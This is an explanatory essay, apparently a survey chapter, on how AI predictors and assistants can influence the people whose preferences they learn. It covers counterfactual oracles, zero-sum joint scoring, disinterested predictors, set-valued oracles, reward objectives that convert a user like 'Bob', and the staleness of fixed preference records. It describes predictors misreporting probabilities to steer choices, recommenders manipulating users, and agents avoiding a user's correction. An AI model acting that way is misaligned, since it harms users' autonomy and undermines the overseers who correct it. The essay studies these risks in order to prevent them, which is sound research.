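For example, if a company would earn 6 when nobody sees the forecast, the trained oracle forecasts 6. Once people read the forecast, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is too low by 1.8.

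A different forecast would have come true. To find it, let p stand for both the forecast and the resulting profit:

p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p

This gives 0.4p = 4.2, so p = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do best to announce 10.5, which would raise the company's profit by 75%. The company would presumably welcome that, but the same incentive can favour a forecast of ruin if that forecast is self-fulfilling.

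During training, the error on hidden answers fell to zero, but the error on published answers did not. The network learns only from erasures, where each company's profit is a fixed number that it can learn to predict. It gets no feedback on published answers, so by the formula above they stay wrong by 0.3 times the profit the company would have made without a forecast, however long training lasts. If people ask about all 26 companies equally often, the average squared error settles at about 19. This remaining error measures the oracle's influence on the companies, and training it away would be a mistake, because the network could do that only by learning to make self-fulfilling forecasts.

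### Current evidence in small amounts

After deployment, erasing an answer before anyone reads it recreates the main advantage of a fixed record for that one answer. Suppose Alice's assistant forecasts what she will choose for dinner on Friday. The forecast may influence her choice if she reads it. When an erasure hides it, her choice is evidence of what she wants this week without that influence, which a record that closed in January can't provide.

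This also makes the counterfactual easier to check. An erasure concerns a single answer, and when it happens, the world in which nobody read that answer is the real one and can be observed. A counterfactual reward function depends instead on a world in which the system followed a harmless policy all along, which nobody ever observes.

The drawback is that erasures are rare. At a rate of 1%, people have to ask 100 questions on average for each scored answer. An analyst needs roughly 1,000 scored answers, and so about 100,000 questions, to estimate how often users prefer one option to another to within about three percentage points. A company with millions of users could collect these in a day. But a person who asks ten questions a day would produce only about 36 scored answers in a year, which is very few for learning that person's preferences. The learning curves for the 26 companies count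 only the erased episodes, so they leave out all the questions that go unscored.

Raising the rate to 10% cuts the 100,000 questions to 10,000 but leaves one question in ten unanswered. Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow several questions within the same erasure event and add the scores together. Each erasure then yields more feedback, although answers about the same people at the same moment will partly repeat one another. Neither measure shortens the wait for outcomes, so feedback on a question about what people will think in five years still takes five years to arrive.

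### Where the protection stops

The automatic system must be able to score the answer. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, the answer is useful only if someone tests the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. Many questions about values have no such test. An oracle can forecast what Alice will choose or say, but no later measurement can show what she would want after careful reflection. Erasures therefore protect the evidence but don't solve the older problem of inferring what people want from what they do.

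People must also not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If the first oracle can foresee that they will, its best answer becomes a forecast of a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, and the second oracle's answer may be self-fulfilling. People instead need the expected outcome given that both oracles' answers stay hidden. This rule is hard to follow, because people still lack an answer after an erasure and can now open another assistant to get one.

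The guarantee also requires that each question be a separate episode, so that the oracle gains nothing from later ones. If training rewarded its total accuracy over a year, an answer published in March could raise its score on an erased case in June by making people more predictable. Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest that operators could accidentally restore this incentive by repeatedly copying the most successful oracles.

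Each erasure hides only one answer, which is the most serious limit for learning values. If 1% of answers are erased, Alice has read about 99 of the assistant's last 100 suggestions, and her unprompted choice on Friday still reflects them. The oracle has no incentive to change her over time, but it may do so as a side effect, and the result will be recorded in the erased cases as her own preference. To measure this accumulated influence, researchers would need to compare her with people who have never used the assistant.

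### Imagined erasures

Some later designs try to get the same honest answer without withholding any answers from readers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an oracle that can only display text on a screen. It works out which text would best predict a world in which people always see a blank screen, then displays that text in the real world.

However, real users of this oracle never see a blank screen, so it has no direct evidence of what they would do if they did. The paper interprets Armstrong and O'Rourke's real erasures as exploration, meaning actions that a learning system takes to get information it could not get otherwise. It also suggests using evidence from the many past occasions when people received answers to other questions. An answer about tomorrow's weather, for example, gives them no more information about a company's profit than a blank screen does. Using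 this evidence could avoid a great many erasures, provided the system correctly identifies which answers are irrelevant.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, consider the same problem for large language models. They treat a prompt as a description of part of a world, and the model as a predictor of what else one would read there. The model's training text contains no case in which its own predictions changed what people wrote, and none in which they should have but didn't. Training therefore doesn't determine whether the model will allow for its own influence when people ask about the future.

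If an oracle accounts for the effect of its own answer, it might forecast a fall in the stock market that causes the sell-off it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues add that even a model that optimizes only its current answer would score best by predicting outcomes that are both self-fulfilling and very stable, but highly predictable worlds are not generally good for people to live in.

A prompt could state that nobody will read the output, but people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may infer that something strange has happened, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI, and predict accordingly. Ignoring the output would be less strange if people had committed in advance to discarding it whenever a random number generator produced a certain value. The prompt could then say that this value had come up. This is close to a real erasure, but the model might still assign some probability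 to someone having tampered with the generator. Other AI systems might also forecast the model's output, and people could read those forecasts.

Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about this approach, and think the prompt probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI systems. Another option is to ask only about times before the model existed, when its answers could not have affected anything. This resembles a fixed record and is similarly restrictive. But a model that knows it exists may still steer its account of the past toward its own creation.

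### Forecasts for each possible choice

A forecast usually affects an outcome because somebody reacts to it. People can therefore ask what will happen under each action they might take, so that each forecast already specifies the reaction. Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that this is not enough on its own, because the predictor can influence which action people take, and it scores better if they take the one whose result is easier to predict.

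In an example that Hudson takes from earlier work, one action gives a good result 50% of the time and another gives it 25% of the time. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If it reports both chances honestly, the person takes the better action, and the expected score is log 0.5, or about −0.69. If it claims that the better action succeeds only 20% of the time, the person takes the worse one. The predictor has been honest about that one, and its expected score rises to

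0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75 ≈ −0.56

The lie improves the predictor's score and halves the person's chance of a good result.

Hudson uses two predictors and gives each one its own score minus its rival's. An action whose result is easier to predict raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains by steering the person toward it. For each action, the person goes by the more favourable of the two forecasts. If one predictor forecasts 20% for the better action while the other honestly forecasts 50%, the person still takes that action, and the dishonest predictor loses about 0.22 on average. Hudson proved that this arrangement leads the person to take the best action, and that only a zero-sum rule of this kind can guarantee this without first specifying which outcomes people prefer.

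Hudson also ran simulations with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately training predictors in a way that let them gain by influencing the user's choice. Ordinary predictors became more accurate about the actions users took but less accurate across all the actions, and users' results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and users' results kept rising. It also reduced manipulation in predictors that had already learned to manipulate. The main proofs assume all the predictors know the true probabilities, which real ones won't.

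Joint scoring protects the person's decision more than it protects the evidence a designer later takes from people's behaviour, because people still read the forecasts and are affected by them. A designer who wants evidence free of those effects still needs erasures or an older record.

### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

Hiding answers and changing the score both start from a system that will exploit any available way to raise its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, which is designed to avoid creating such a system. It generates theories that could explain a fixed body of data and answers questions by combining their predictions, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. Training adjusts only the system's internal parameters, and none of its outputs during training reach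 the world, so training can't favour an answer for its effect on people.

They also want each question to have exactly one correct probability. If several answers were equally correct, a system with hidden goals could choose among them to influence events. For extra protection, people can ask what would happen if the system's answer had no effect, for example because someone deleted it at once. But the premise must not contradict what the system already knows. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B, so if B is impossible, the result is zero divided by zero. No answer is then better than any other, and the system could again choose among them. A second copy of the system can check whether showing people the answer would do harm.

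*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the argument for the predicting part of this design. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in which outcomes its answers bring about. To produce one, developers must never reward, rank or select predictors based on what happens when people use the answers, even when deciding which saved version to keep. The predictor can still forecast those consequences when someone asks.

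The training data also distinguish facts from statements. If Alice writes that she loves crisps, the record shows that she wrote this, and the predictor estimates separately whether she does love them. It makes sense to treat ratings the same way. A thumbs up is then evidence that a user approved of a reply, and the predictor doesn't have to assume that the reply was good for the user.

The dataset stays fixed during a training run, so any observed effects of a published answer can only enter a larger dataset for a future run. Each run on newer data therefore moves the cutoff forward and brings back the slow feedback loop between versions, although training never rewards a predictor for its part in that loop.

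For answers that people will read, the 2026 design takes a different approach from the counterfactual oracle's. It treats publication as an action and asks what would happen as a result. A published probability q should satisfy

q = the predictor's probability of the event, given that people see q

For the company that would earn 6 without a forecast, the same condition gives 10.5. Some questions have several consistent answers, and others have none. A separate program then decides what to publish, using rules that people write in advance and can audit. It might choose the consistent answer with the lowest predicted harm or, if there is none, the answer that comes closest to being consistent.

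The central safety result in the 2026 paper is a bound:

probability of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data about equally well, before training makes any of them more likely, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and they expect C to be modest because training never rewards those errors for their effects. Both expectations are plausible, but nobody has measured either quantity in a working system. The bound also doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

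### Does the answer describe the wrong world?

A counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody will read its answer, so its premise is false once someone does. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world whenever the outcome depends on what the reader believes. Heitzig sees nothing wrong with influence itself, because people consult oracles wanting the answer to affect what they do. The danger is letting the oracle choose between several answers that would each come true if given.

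In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also see the answer. If the oracle answers 10%, money and effort dwindle and 10% proves correct. If it answers 90%, everyone works harder and that proves correct instead. An answer of 80% would also come true, though only precariously. By picking one of these numbers, the oracle decides the startup's prospects, and the question gives it no basis for choosing among them.

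The alternative is for the oracle to report a set of probabilities, selected by a rule that leaves it no choice. Heitzig's rule requires the set to contain exactly those probabilities that could result from people acting on the whole set or any part of it. Several sets may qualify, and the oracle reports the smallest. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest one exists.

In simple cases, the answer is a range that anyone can calculate. The oracle starts with the value that would result if it gave no answer, calculates what would result if it announced that value, and repeats the step with each new result. For the company with an undisturbed profit of 6, this produces 6, 7.8, 8.88, 9.53 and so on toward 10.5. If investors react to a range as they would to its midpoint, the oracle reports "6 to 10.5". The lower end is the counterfactual oracle's answer, and the upper end is the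 self-fulfilling answer.

Suppose the founder's chance of success is 40% if the oracle says nothing, and that a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the numbers within it would. The calculation then moves down from 40% and gives a range of 10% to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90%, because people who start from 40% would never reach them. Heitzig also offers a version that includes every self-fulfilling answer, which here would run from 10% to 90%, too wide to help the founder much. The oracle's designers still have to choose between the two versions, but this is better than leaving the choice to the oracle, because they can make it once, in public and before they know the question.

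A harder practical problem is that the oracle needs to know how people would react to many reports it never makes, but only the report it makes has an observable outcome. Heitzig lists this as an open question. The calculation also starts from what happens when the oracle gives no answer, and the most direct way to learn this is to withhold some answers at random. A set-valued oracle may therefore need erasures as well.

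Defenders of the counterfactual oracle can also reply that people often want to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. The paper on counterfactual planning gives the example of asking an oracle to identify future risks. A good warning describes what will happen if nobody heeds it, and it succeeds if people act and the prediction turns out wrong. A self-consistent forecast would have to describe a risk that remains after everyone has read about it.

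This reply doesn't help an investor who needs to know what the company will actually earn. A forecast of 6 is too low, and a range or a self-consistent answer would be more useful. The defenders have the stronger case when the goal is to learn values. If Alice's assistant announces that she will want crisps on Friday, and she wants them because it said so, the forecast is accurate but is weak evidence of what she wanted before she read it.

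## Why pursuing fixed values can still change people

A system with a fixed target still influences the people around it. If Alice's assistant pursues what she wanted on 1 January, its suggestions may have changed what she wants by June. Fixing the record removes the reward for changing the evidence, but it doesn't determine what the assistant is allowed to do to Alice while pursuing her recorded wishes.

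### Treating preferences as part of what changes

The standard model of a learning agent has a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a rule for how the world responds to each action, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues, who invented the examples of Alice and Bob, replace the single reward function with a family of them. At any moment a person is in some cognitive state, θ, which includes everything that affects how they judge events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. R_θ is the reward function of a person in that state. The cognitive state changes along with the world, according to a rule

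T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which gives the probability that the world moves from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ when the system takes action a. Because a appears in the rule, the system's actions can affect how the person will judge later events.

Carroll and colleagues define R_θ as whatever the best available method of learning reward functions would return if researchers applied it to the person now. They don't claim that it captures what someone wants deep down, and such a method would also pick up passing moods and mistaken beliefs. If researchers applied it to the same person eighty years apart, they would almost certainly get different reward functions.

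As before, a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the courses their cognitive state could take, compared with what they would be if the system did nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person.

The model leaves open which of a person's reward functions should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system can often do nothing useful. Two of them matter most for a fixed record:

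real-time reward = Σ_t R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

initial reward = Σ_t R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

where θt is the person's cognitive state at step t and θ0 is their state at the start. The real-time-reward objective scores each step by the preferences the person holds at that step. The initial-reward objective scores every step by the preferences they held at the start. A designer could instead count the person's preferences as part of the state of the world and go back to a single reward function, but someone would still have to decide whose scores that function contains.

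A recommender trained to collect clicks over a long period comes close to pursuing the real-time objective, while a system that pursues what people wanted at a cutoff comes close to pursuing the initial one. Carroll and colleagues also place two other cases near the initial objective. One is Shah and colleagues' robot, which infers people's preferences from the state of a room, and the other is any system that learns a reward model once and then trains against it over long simulated conversations. Ordinary training on single replies fits the initial objective less well, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

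### Bob under both objectives

In the example of the recommender that can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, Bob is always either his natural self or his converted self. Showing him conspiracy material makes him converted at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural self. He scores each step as follows:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy material |
|---|---|---|
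| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob would not want the material even if he became a conspiracy theorist, and converted Bob would want it even if he lost interest.

Under the real-time-reward objective, converting Bob yields 0 over two steps and leaving him alone yields 20. Over three steps, converting him yields 100 and leaving him alone yields 30. A system that plans more than two steps ahead therefore converts him.

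The initial-reward objective scores every exposure as −100, however much Bob comes to enjoy it, so the system leaves him alone whatever its horizon. In this example, the fixed record protects him as intended.

The initial-reward objective protects Bob because his natural preferences were the ones recorded. Suppose an earlier recommender had converted him before the cutoff. The objective would then give 100 points for every exposure and take away 100 for every step without one, so the system would keep him converted. If he returned to his natural preferences for some unrelated reason, the system would convert him again, even though he would now score the material at −100. The real-time objective does less harm here if little time remains. With two steps left, reconverting Bob yields 0 and leaving him alone yields 20, so a real-time system would leave him alone. A system using the initial-reward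 objective would reconvert him even at the last step.

The danger of the real-time objective grows with the horizon, as Carroll and colleagues' theorem about irreversible changes showed. Changing a person loses a limited number of points, while the gain grows with every further step. Bob doesn't strictly satisfy the theorem's conditions, since he recovers when the system stops, but the same arithmetic applies to him. If his first exposure subtracted 10,000 points instead of 100, converting him would still raise the total over horizons of 113 steps or more.

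A real-time system can even change a person when both the original and the changed person would prefer that it did nothing. In another of their examples, the original person's reward function gives 5 points if the system does nothing and 0 if it exerts influence, while the changed person's gives 25 and 20. The real-time objective still favours influence at every step but the last, because the changed person scores both options 20 points higher. An initial-reward system would do nothing.

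### Lock-in from a fixed target

Lock-in usually means that a whole society's values become entrenched. Carroll and colleagues use the term for an AI system keeping a single person in a state they would otherwise leave, as with the converted Bob. A more everyday example is a therapy chatbot that learns its user's preferences at the start and is trained to satisfy them over many conversations. If the user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at first, the chatbot may encourage those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

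A system can also keep someone's preferences fixed by blocking the experiences that would change them. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which a person and a robot put onions into pots and deliver the soups. Doing a job makes the person like it more. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight they put on onion work, with the rest going to deliveries. Each onion moves w halfway to 1, and each delivery moves it halfway to 0.

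Suppose the person starts out caring only about deliveries, so w is 0. As they walk past the onions, they could easily drop one into a pot on the way back. But this would raise w to ½, and they would then prefer to do more onion work and make fewer deliveries, which is a loss by their initial preferences. A robot with the initial-reward objective therefore has a reason to stop them from ever using an onion, even though using one here would raise the team's score. A real-time robot has the opposite incentive. Each soup needs three onions but only one delivery, so a person who likes onion work gets more enjoyment from every soup. The robot could block the plates until the person gave up on deliveries and switched to onion work.

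Lock-in doesn't require a system that plans. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. They represent a person's values, V, as a point in space. M is the assistant's picture of those values, and E is the set of values that would serve the person best in present circumstances. Leaving aside the influence of other people and random exploration, V changes at each step by

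α(M − V) + w(E − V)

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull and w here is the speed at which the person learns from experience. The assistant updates its picture by moving M a fraction λ of the way toward V.

A fixed record corresponds to λ = 0. If circumstances then change once and stay changed, it follows from these equations that the person's values settle at

(αM + wE) / (α + w)

When α and w are equal, the person's values move halfway from the old ones to those that would suit the new circumstances, then stop. If λ is above zero, the assistant updates its picture of the person's values as they change, and they eventually reach the ones that suit the new circumstances. The assistant in this model has no incentive to hold the person back. The pull toward its picture represents the effect of relying on an assistant that keeps acting on what it knows about the user.

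Tomašev and colleagues assume this pull rather than measure it. They also assume that one set of values suits a person's circumstances best, though they don't claim that these values are morally better. In their model, people use an assistant less as its picture of them becomes less accurate, but it pulls on them just as strongly, so the model probably overstates lock-in for people who are free to switch assistants. The model also points to a less visible danger, which the paper calls a trust trap. An assistant that keeps its user's values close to its old picture of them continues to match the user well, so the user has little reason to stop relying on it, even as those values become less suited to the user's changing circumstances.

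Qiu and colleagues studied a different route to lock-in, in which models keep relearning beliefs from people they have already influenced. A closed record breaks that loop but still pulls people toward old values. Reopening the record may not free someone who is already locked in. For example, if developers ask Bob what he wants after he has been converted, he will ask for more conspiracy material.

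### Derek becomes a poet

In the examples of Bob and the cook, a fixed target keeps people's preferences where they started, but it can also change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike the life.

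An assistant with the initial-reward objective encourages Derek to write because his first ambition favours it. Once he is a poet, his new reward function gives the life −10 at every step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still uses the old function. After fifty steps, Derek's own scores for the life total −500, whereas an assistant with the real-time-reward objective would have left him alone. Derek's new scores don't count towards the initial-reward assistant's total, so it would act the same way if they were −1,000 a step. Carroll and colleagues therefore say that the initial-reward objective can be arbitrarily bad by the standard of real-time reward.

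Someone who values achievement above happiness might reply that Derek got what he asked for. A better defence of the fixed target is that the record could include what people want for their later selves. If Derek had cared at the cutoff about being content with his life, the objective would have counted his misery against poetry. Hibbard's simulated evaluators, who explore a future before they rate it, might notice the misery and rate that future lower. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions in their model can't directly score a change from one set of preferences to another. Adding this ability would help people who thought about such changes before the cutoff, as Alice did when she asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for junk food. It would do little for people who never considered how they might change.

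Parfit discussed the present-aim theory, the view that a person should act on their present aims without giving special weight to future ones. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the initial-reward objective, but the comparison is loose because a person's present aims change as the person does. If Derek acts on his present aims, he can give up poetry once he dislikes it, whereas an assistant tied to his first ambition will keep urging him to write.

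Sometimes the easiest way to satisfy an old preference is to change the present one. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. He scores this situation at −1. The system can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims higher. By his original standard, the best result is for him to aim for three units, because he will then drink two. But he now wants more and worries about it, so he scores the result at −5. Carroll and colleagues admit that the case is implausible, although exaggerating a target is a familiar way to get someone part of the way there.

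Fixing the values a system pursues removes only the reward for changing that target. The system can still gain by influencing people in ways that serve the old target, including by changing what they want now or keeping them from resisting.

### Why two definitions disagree

A fixed target would count as a success under Everitt and colleagues' narrower definition, by which an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. They examine agents that judge the whole future by their current reward function. Such an agent gains nothing directly by changing that function, because later changes don't affect the score.

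Whether such an agent accepts correction depends on how it plans. In Everitt and colleagues' grid of rocks and diamonds, an agent that expects the user to correct its mistaken reward for rocks avoids the user, because it would stop collecting rocks once corrected. An agent that plans as if its reward function will never change has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds. They proved that the second kind of agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function if the function affects the world only through the agent's actions and its scores depend only on the state of the world.

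By this definition, Derek's unhappiness is a side effect, because the assistant would get the same reward if he loved being a poet. Everitt and colleagues leave side effects to future work.

Carroll and colleagues include side effects on purpose. Under their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if its best policies leave people's preferences different from how inaction would have left them. They give the extreme example of an agent rewarded for acting as randomly as possible. If its random actions happen to change people's preferences, the definition is met, even though the reward has nothing to do with people. Calling this an incentive is odd, but the narrower approach relies on side effects being fairly harmless, and Carroll and colleagues point out that Farquhar and colleagues' own simulated recommender casts doubt on this.

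The narrow definition helps a designer work out whether a more capable system would look for ways to alter its target. The broad one helps predict whether people will end up changed, though neither definition establishes whether that change is bad.

Even under the narrow definition, a system with a fixed target can have an instrumental goal of changing what a person wants. Everitt and colleagues' proof concerns the reward function inside the agent, which designers can keep from affecting the world directly. Charlie's present aim is different, because he acts on it. When the system raises his aim, he drinks more, which increases the system's reward. Changing what Charlie wants is therefore an instrumental goal by their definition, although changing the system's target is not.

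The agents in Everitt and colleagues' design have one advantage over a closed record, which is that people can update their reward functions. If someone kept updating the assistant's reward function to match Derek's current preferences, the assistant would still lead him into poetry, but it would stop encouraging him once he disliked it.

### Chosen numbers and the meaning of inaction

Carroll and colleagues chose the scores in these examples, so a sceptic might suspect that they picked them to produce the conclusions. A defender of the real-time objective could say that if Bob's scores are correct, converting him is the right thing to do, since he loses 100 points once and gains 100 many times. Carroll and colleagues reply that this adds natural Bob's points to converted Bob's as if both used the same scale, and nobody has shown that they do. One could let natural Bob's objection grow with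 the horizon, so that the gains from conversion never outweighed it. But converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the escalation would never end.

The objection is weaker against the examples about fixed targets, because the system's behaviour there depends on the scores of only one self. If the record is of converted Bob, the system will still pull him back even if he prefers the conspiracy material by one point instead of 200. Derek's later scores don't affect what his assistant does, and only show how bad the result is by his later standard.

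The scores also don't determine which self's values should be recorded. Carroll and colleagues reuse Bob's scores for Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She scores a nudge at −100 when tired and 100 when energised. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her, although in the model this affects her exactly as the recommender affects Bob. If the record is fixed while Diana is tired, an initial-reward trainer won't nudge her.

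One might also doubt that an AI system could move people between such states. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which brief conversations with an AI system weakened people's conspiracy beliefs by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This change was much smaller than Bob's and in the opposite direction, but it suggests that even firmly held beliefs can shift.

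Inaction is the weaker part of the model because it can mean several things. For a person who uses an assistant every day, it could mean that the assistant stays silent, gives some standard answer, or never existed, and each would leave the person with somewhat different preferences. Studies of whether social media recommenders amplify certain content have the same problem. Researchers have compared these systems with chronological feeds, random recommendations, other recommenders, and no platform at all. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat recommending ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

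Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that any system that structures how people interact is bound to influence them, and that even measuring their preferences does so. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment when its results are described in terms of survival rather than deaths, although the results are identical. The way an assistant asks Alice what she wants may therefore affect her answer. Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should set limits on influence and make sure people would endorse it on reflection, instead of treating preferences as fixed targets.

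This criticism makes it hard to say how much influence a system has had, since the amount depends on the baseline. But the fixed target still fails in Derek's case whatever baseline a designer picks, because Derek ends up in a life he scores at −10 a step, with an assistant that keeps urging him to stay in it. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, and they recommend extra caution about influence where it is hardest to define.

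## How a fixed record goes out of date

Closing a record does more harm the faster the record goes out of date, which can happen in three ways. Suppose Alice's record closes on 1 January. By June, her preferences may have changed because she has become a vegetarian. Or her preferences may be the same, but a doctor has told her that she has diabetes, which she never had to weigh against sugar before. Or nothing in her life may have changed, but the company has trained a newer assistant that writes week-long meal plans, and the record contains only judgments of one-line suggestions.

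These problems need different remedies. Fresh ratings of the meal plans would help the newer assistant even if nobody's tastes had changed. Most machine-learning research on stale preference data is about this last problem, and readers can easily mistake it for evidence that people change.

### Two weeks of kidney decisions

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied how stable moral preferences are by asking members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, such as the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, dependent children and past violent crimes. A session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. Participants could complete up to five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session,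 with the patients and features reordered so that people would not recognise the repeats. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

People reversed their answers to repeated cases about 6–20% of the time, depending on the case. Reversals were rarest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models from different sessions agreed about new pairs of patients. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

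They then split the participants at the median on both measures; 147 people were stable on both and 153 were unstable on both. Small neural networks trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's pooled choices, but that model did worse for all groups.

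For the unstable group, errors also became more frequent as more questions separated the test from the training data. This trend was significant in three of the four training sessions and narrowly missed significance in the other, but it was fairly shallow. For networks trained on the first session, the fitted error rate started at about 24% in the unstable group and 14% in the stable one, and rose by only a few percentage points over all the later sessions.

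The 16-point gap is therefore a poor measure of staleness. If someone randomly departs from their usual answer to a hard case 20% of the time, no model can predict their answer more than 80% of the time, however recent its data. Only the rise in errors over time suggests that the record was ageing. Five sessions took about eight days on average and at most about two weeks, which left little time for the record to age. The 6–20% figure also counts reversals within a single session, and few people could have rethought their moral views in 22 minutes.

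Much of the instability is probably noise, but some may not be. The people with the most consistent answers came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them, perhaps because they were getting tired or because they were working out what they thought. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, which matters for deciding whether such a change should count. They expect larger changes over longer periods.

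### Sixty years of opinion polls

Polls can show how views change over those longer periods. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports the share of Americans who approve of marriage between Black people and White people, which Gallup first asked about in 1958. Approval was 4% that year, 20% in 1968, 64% in 1997 and 94% in 2021.

A record that closed in 1958 would have been wrong by 90 percentage points in 2021, and one that closed in 1968 by 74. No record that closed before the 1997 poll would have shown a majority in favour. If everyone who didn't approve counts as opposed, the Bradley–Terry score of approval relative to disapproval rose from about −3.2 in 1958 to about +2.8 in 2021. A reward model fitted to the 1958 answers would have predicted disapproval with near certainty.

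Some of this change happened because one generation replaced another. Anyone who was an adult in 1958 was at least 81 by 2021, so the old record would have covered almost nobody using a system in 2021. But many people must also have changed their minds. Everyone aged 50 or over in 2021 was at least 20 in 1991, when approval was 64% among adults under 30, 56% among those aged 30–49 and 27% among those aged 50 and over. By 2021, 91% of the over-50s approved. Even if all of them had belonged to the most approving group in 1991, their approval would have risen by 27 points. Leaving aside migration, differences in death rates and sampling error, that rise would have to come mainly from people changing their minds.

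Opinion doesn't always keep moving in the same direction. Support for legal same-sex marriage was 65% in May 2026, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), after a high of 71% in 2022. With some in-between readings from Gallup (2025), the error of a record that closed in various years would be:

| Record closes | Support at the time | Error in May 2026 |
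|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% | 38 points too low |
| 2004 | 42% | 23 points too low |
| 2016 | 61% | 4 points too low |
| 2022 | 71% | 6 points too high |

The record from 2016 is slightly closer to present opinion than the one from 2022. The death penalty is a more extreme case. The Death Penalty Information Center (2025) reports that, according to Gallup, half of Americans supported it in 1972 and 80% in 1994. The Center gives Gallup's figure for October 2026 as 49%. A record from 1972 would therefore be almost exactly right today, while one from 1994 would be wrong by 31 points.

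Designers also can't safely correct an old record by extending the trend. Support for same-sex marriage rose by 44 points between 1996 and 2022, or about 1.7 points a year. Projecting that rate forward from 2022 would have given about 78% for 2026, which is 13 points too high and twice the error of using the 2022 figure unchanged.

Some apparent changes come from the way people are asked. Pew Research Center's *Greater support for death penalty in online panel surveys than telephone surveys* (2026) includes two surveys from September 2019, in which 65% of people surveyed online favoured the death penalty, compared with 55% of those surveyed by telephone. A company that replaced a telephone record with an online one could mistake this difference for a ten-point shift in values. Pollsters also tend to keep asking about contested issues, so these examples may overstate how fast people's values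 change in general.

### Situations the record never covered

A record can fail people whose values haven't changed, because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a system's training data and those in which it is used. The robot that walked over the distant vase had this problem, and Alice's assistant would have it too. Her shopping before her diagnosis fits a reward function in which she likes sweet things, but it fits equally well a reward function in which she likes them only as long as they don't harm her health. Another thousand purchases from the same period would not distinguish the two.

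One partial remedy is to ask people about situations before they arise. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) introduced an early method for this, ReQueST, for agents that must learn about dangers without running into them. ReQueST first learns a model of how the world works from safe or random behaviour, then uses the model to generate imagined behaviour. A person scores each step, and a neural network learns to predict the scores. The agent starts to act only once the person is satisfied with the predictions.

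ReQueST generates four kinds of imagined behaviour:

- behaviour on which several reward models disagree most, because a person's score is then most informative
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which can expose mistakes that an agent would exploit
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which is likely to include dangers
- behaviour as different as possible from what the person has already scored

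Leike and Reddy tested ReQueST, a method that learns by asking questions, on a flat map with a goal and a trap. The agent started in the lower left corner during training, but in the upper right, near the trap, during the test. Methods that learned only from behaviour in the training environment soon found the goal but never learned about the trap, so their agents crashed in roughly 70–90% of tests. ReQueST's crash rate fell to zero as it asked more questions.

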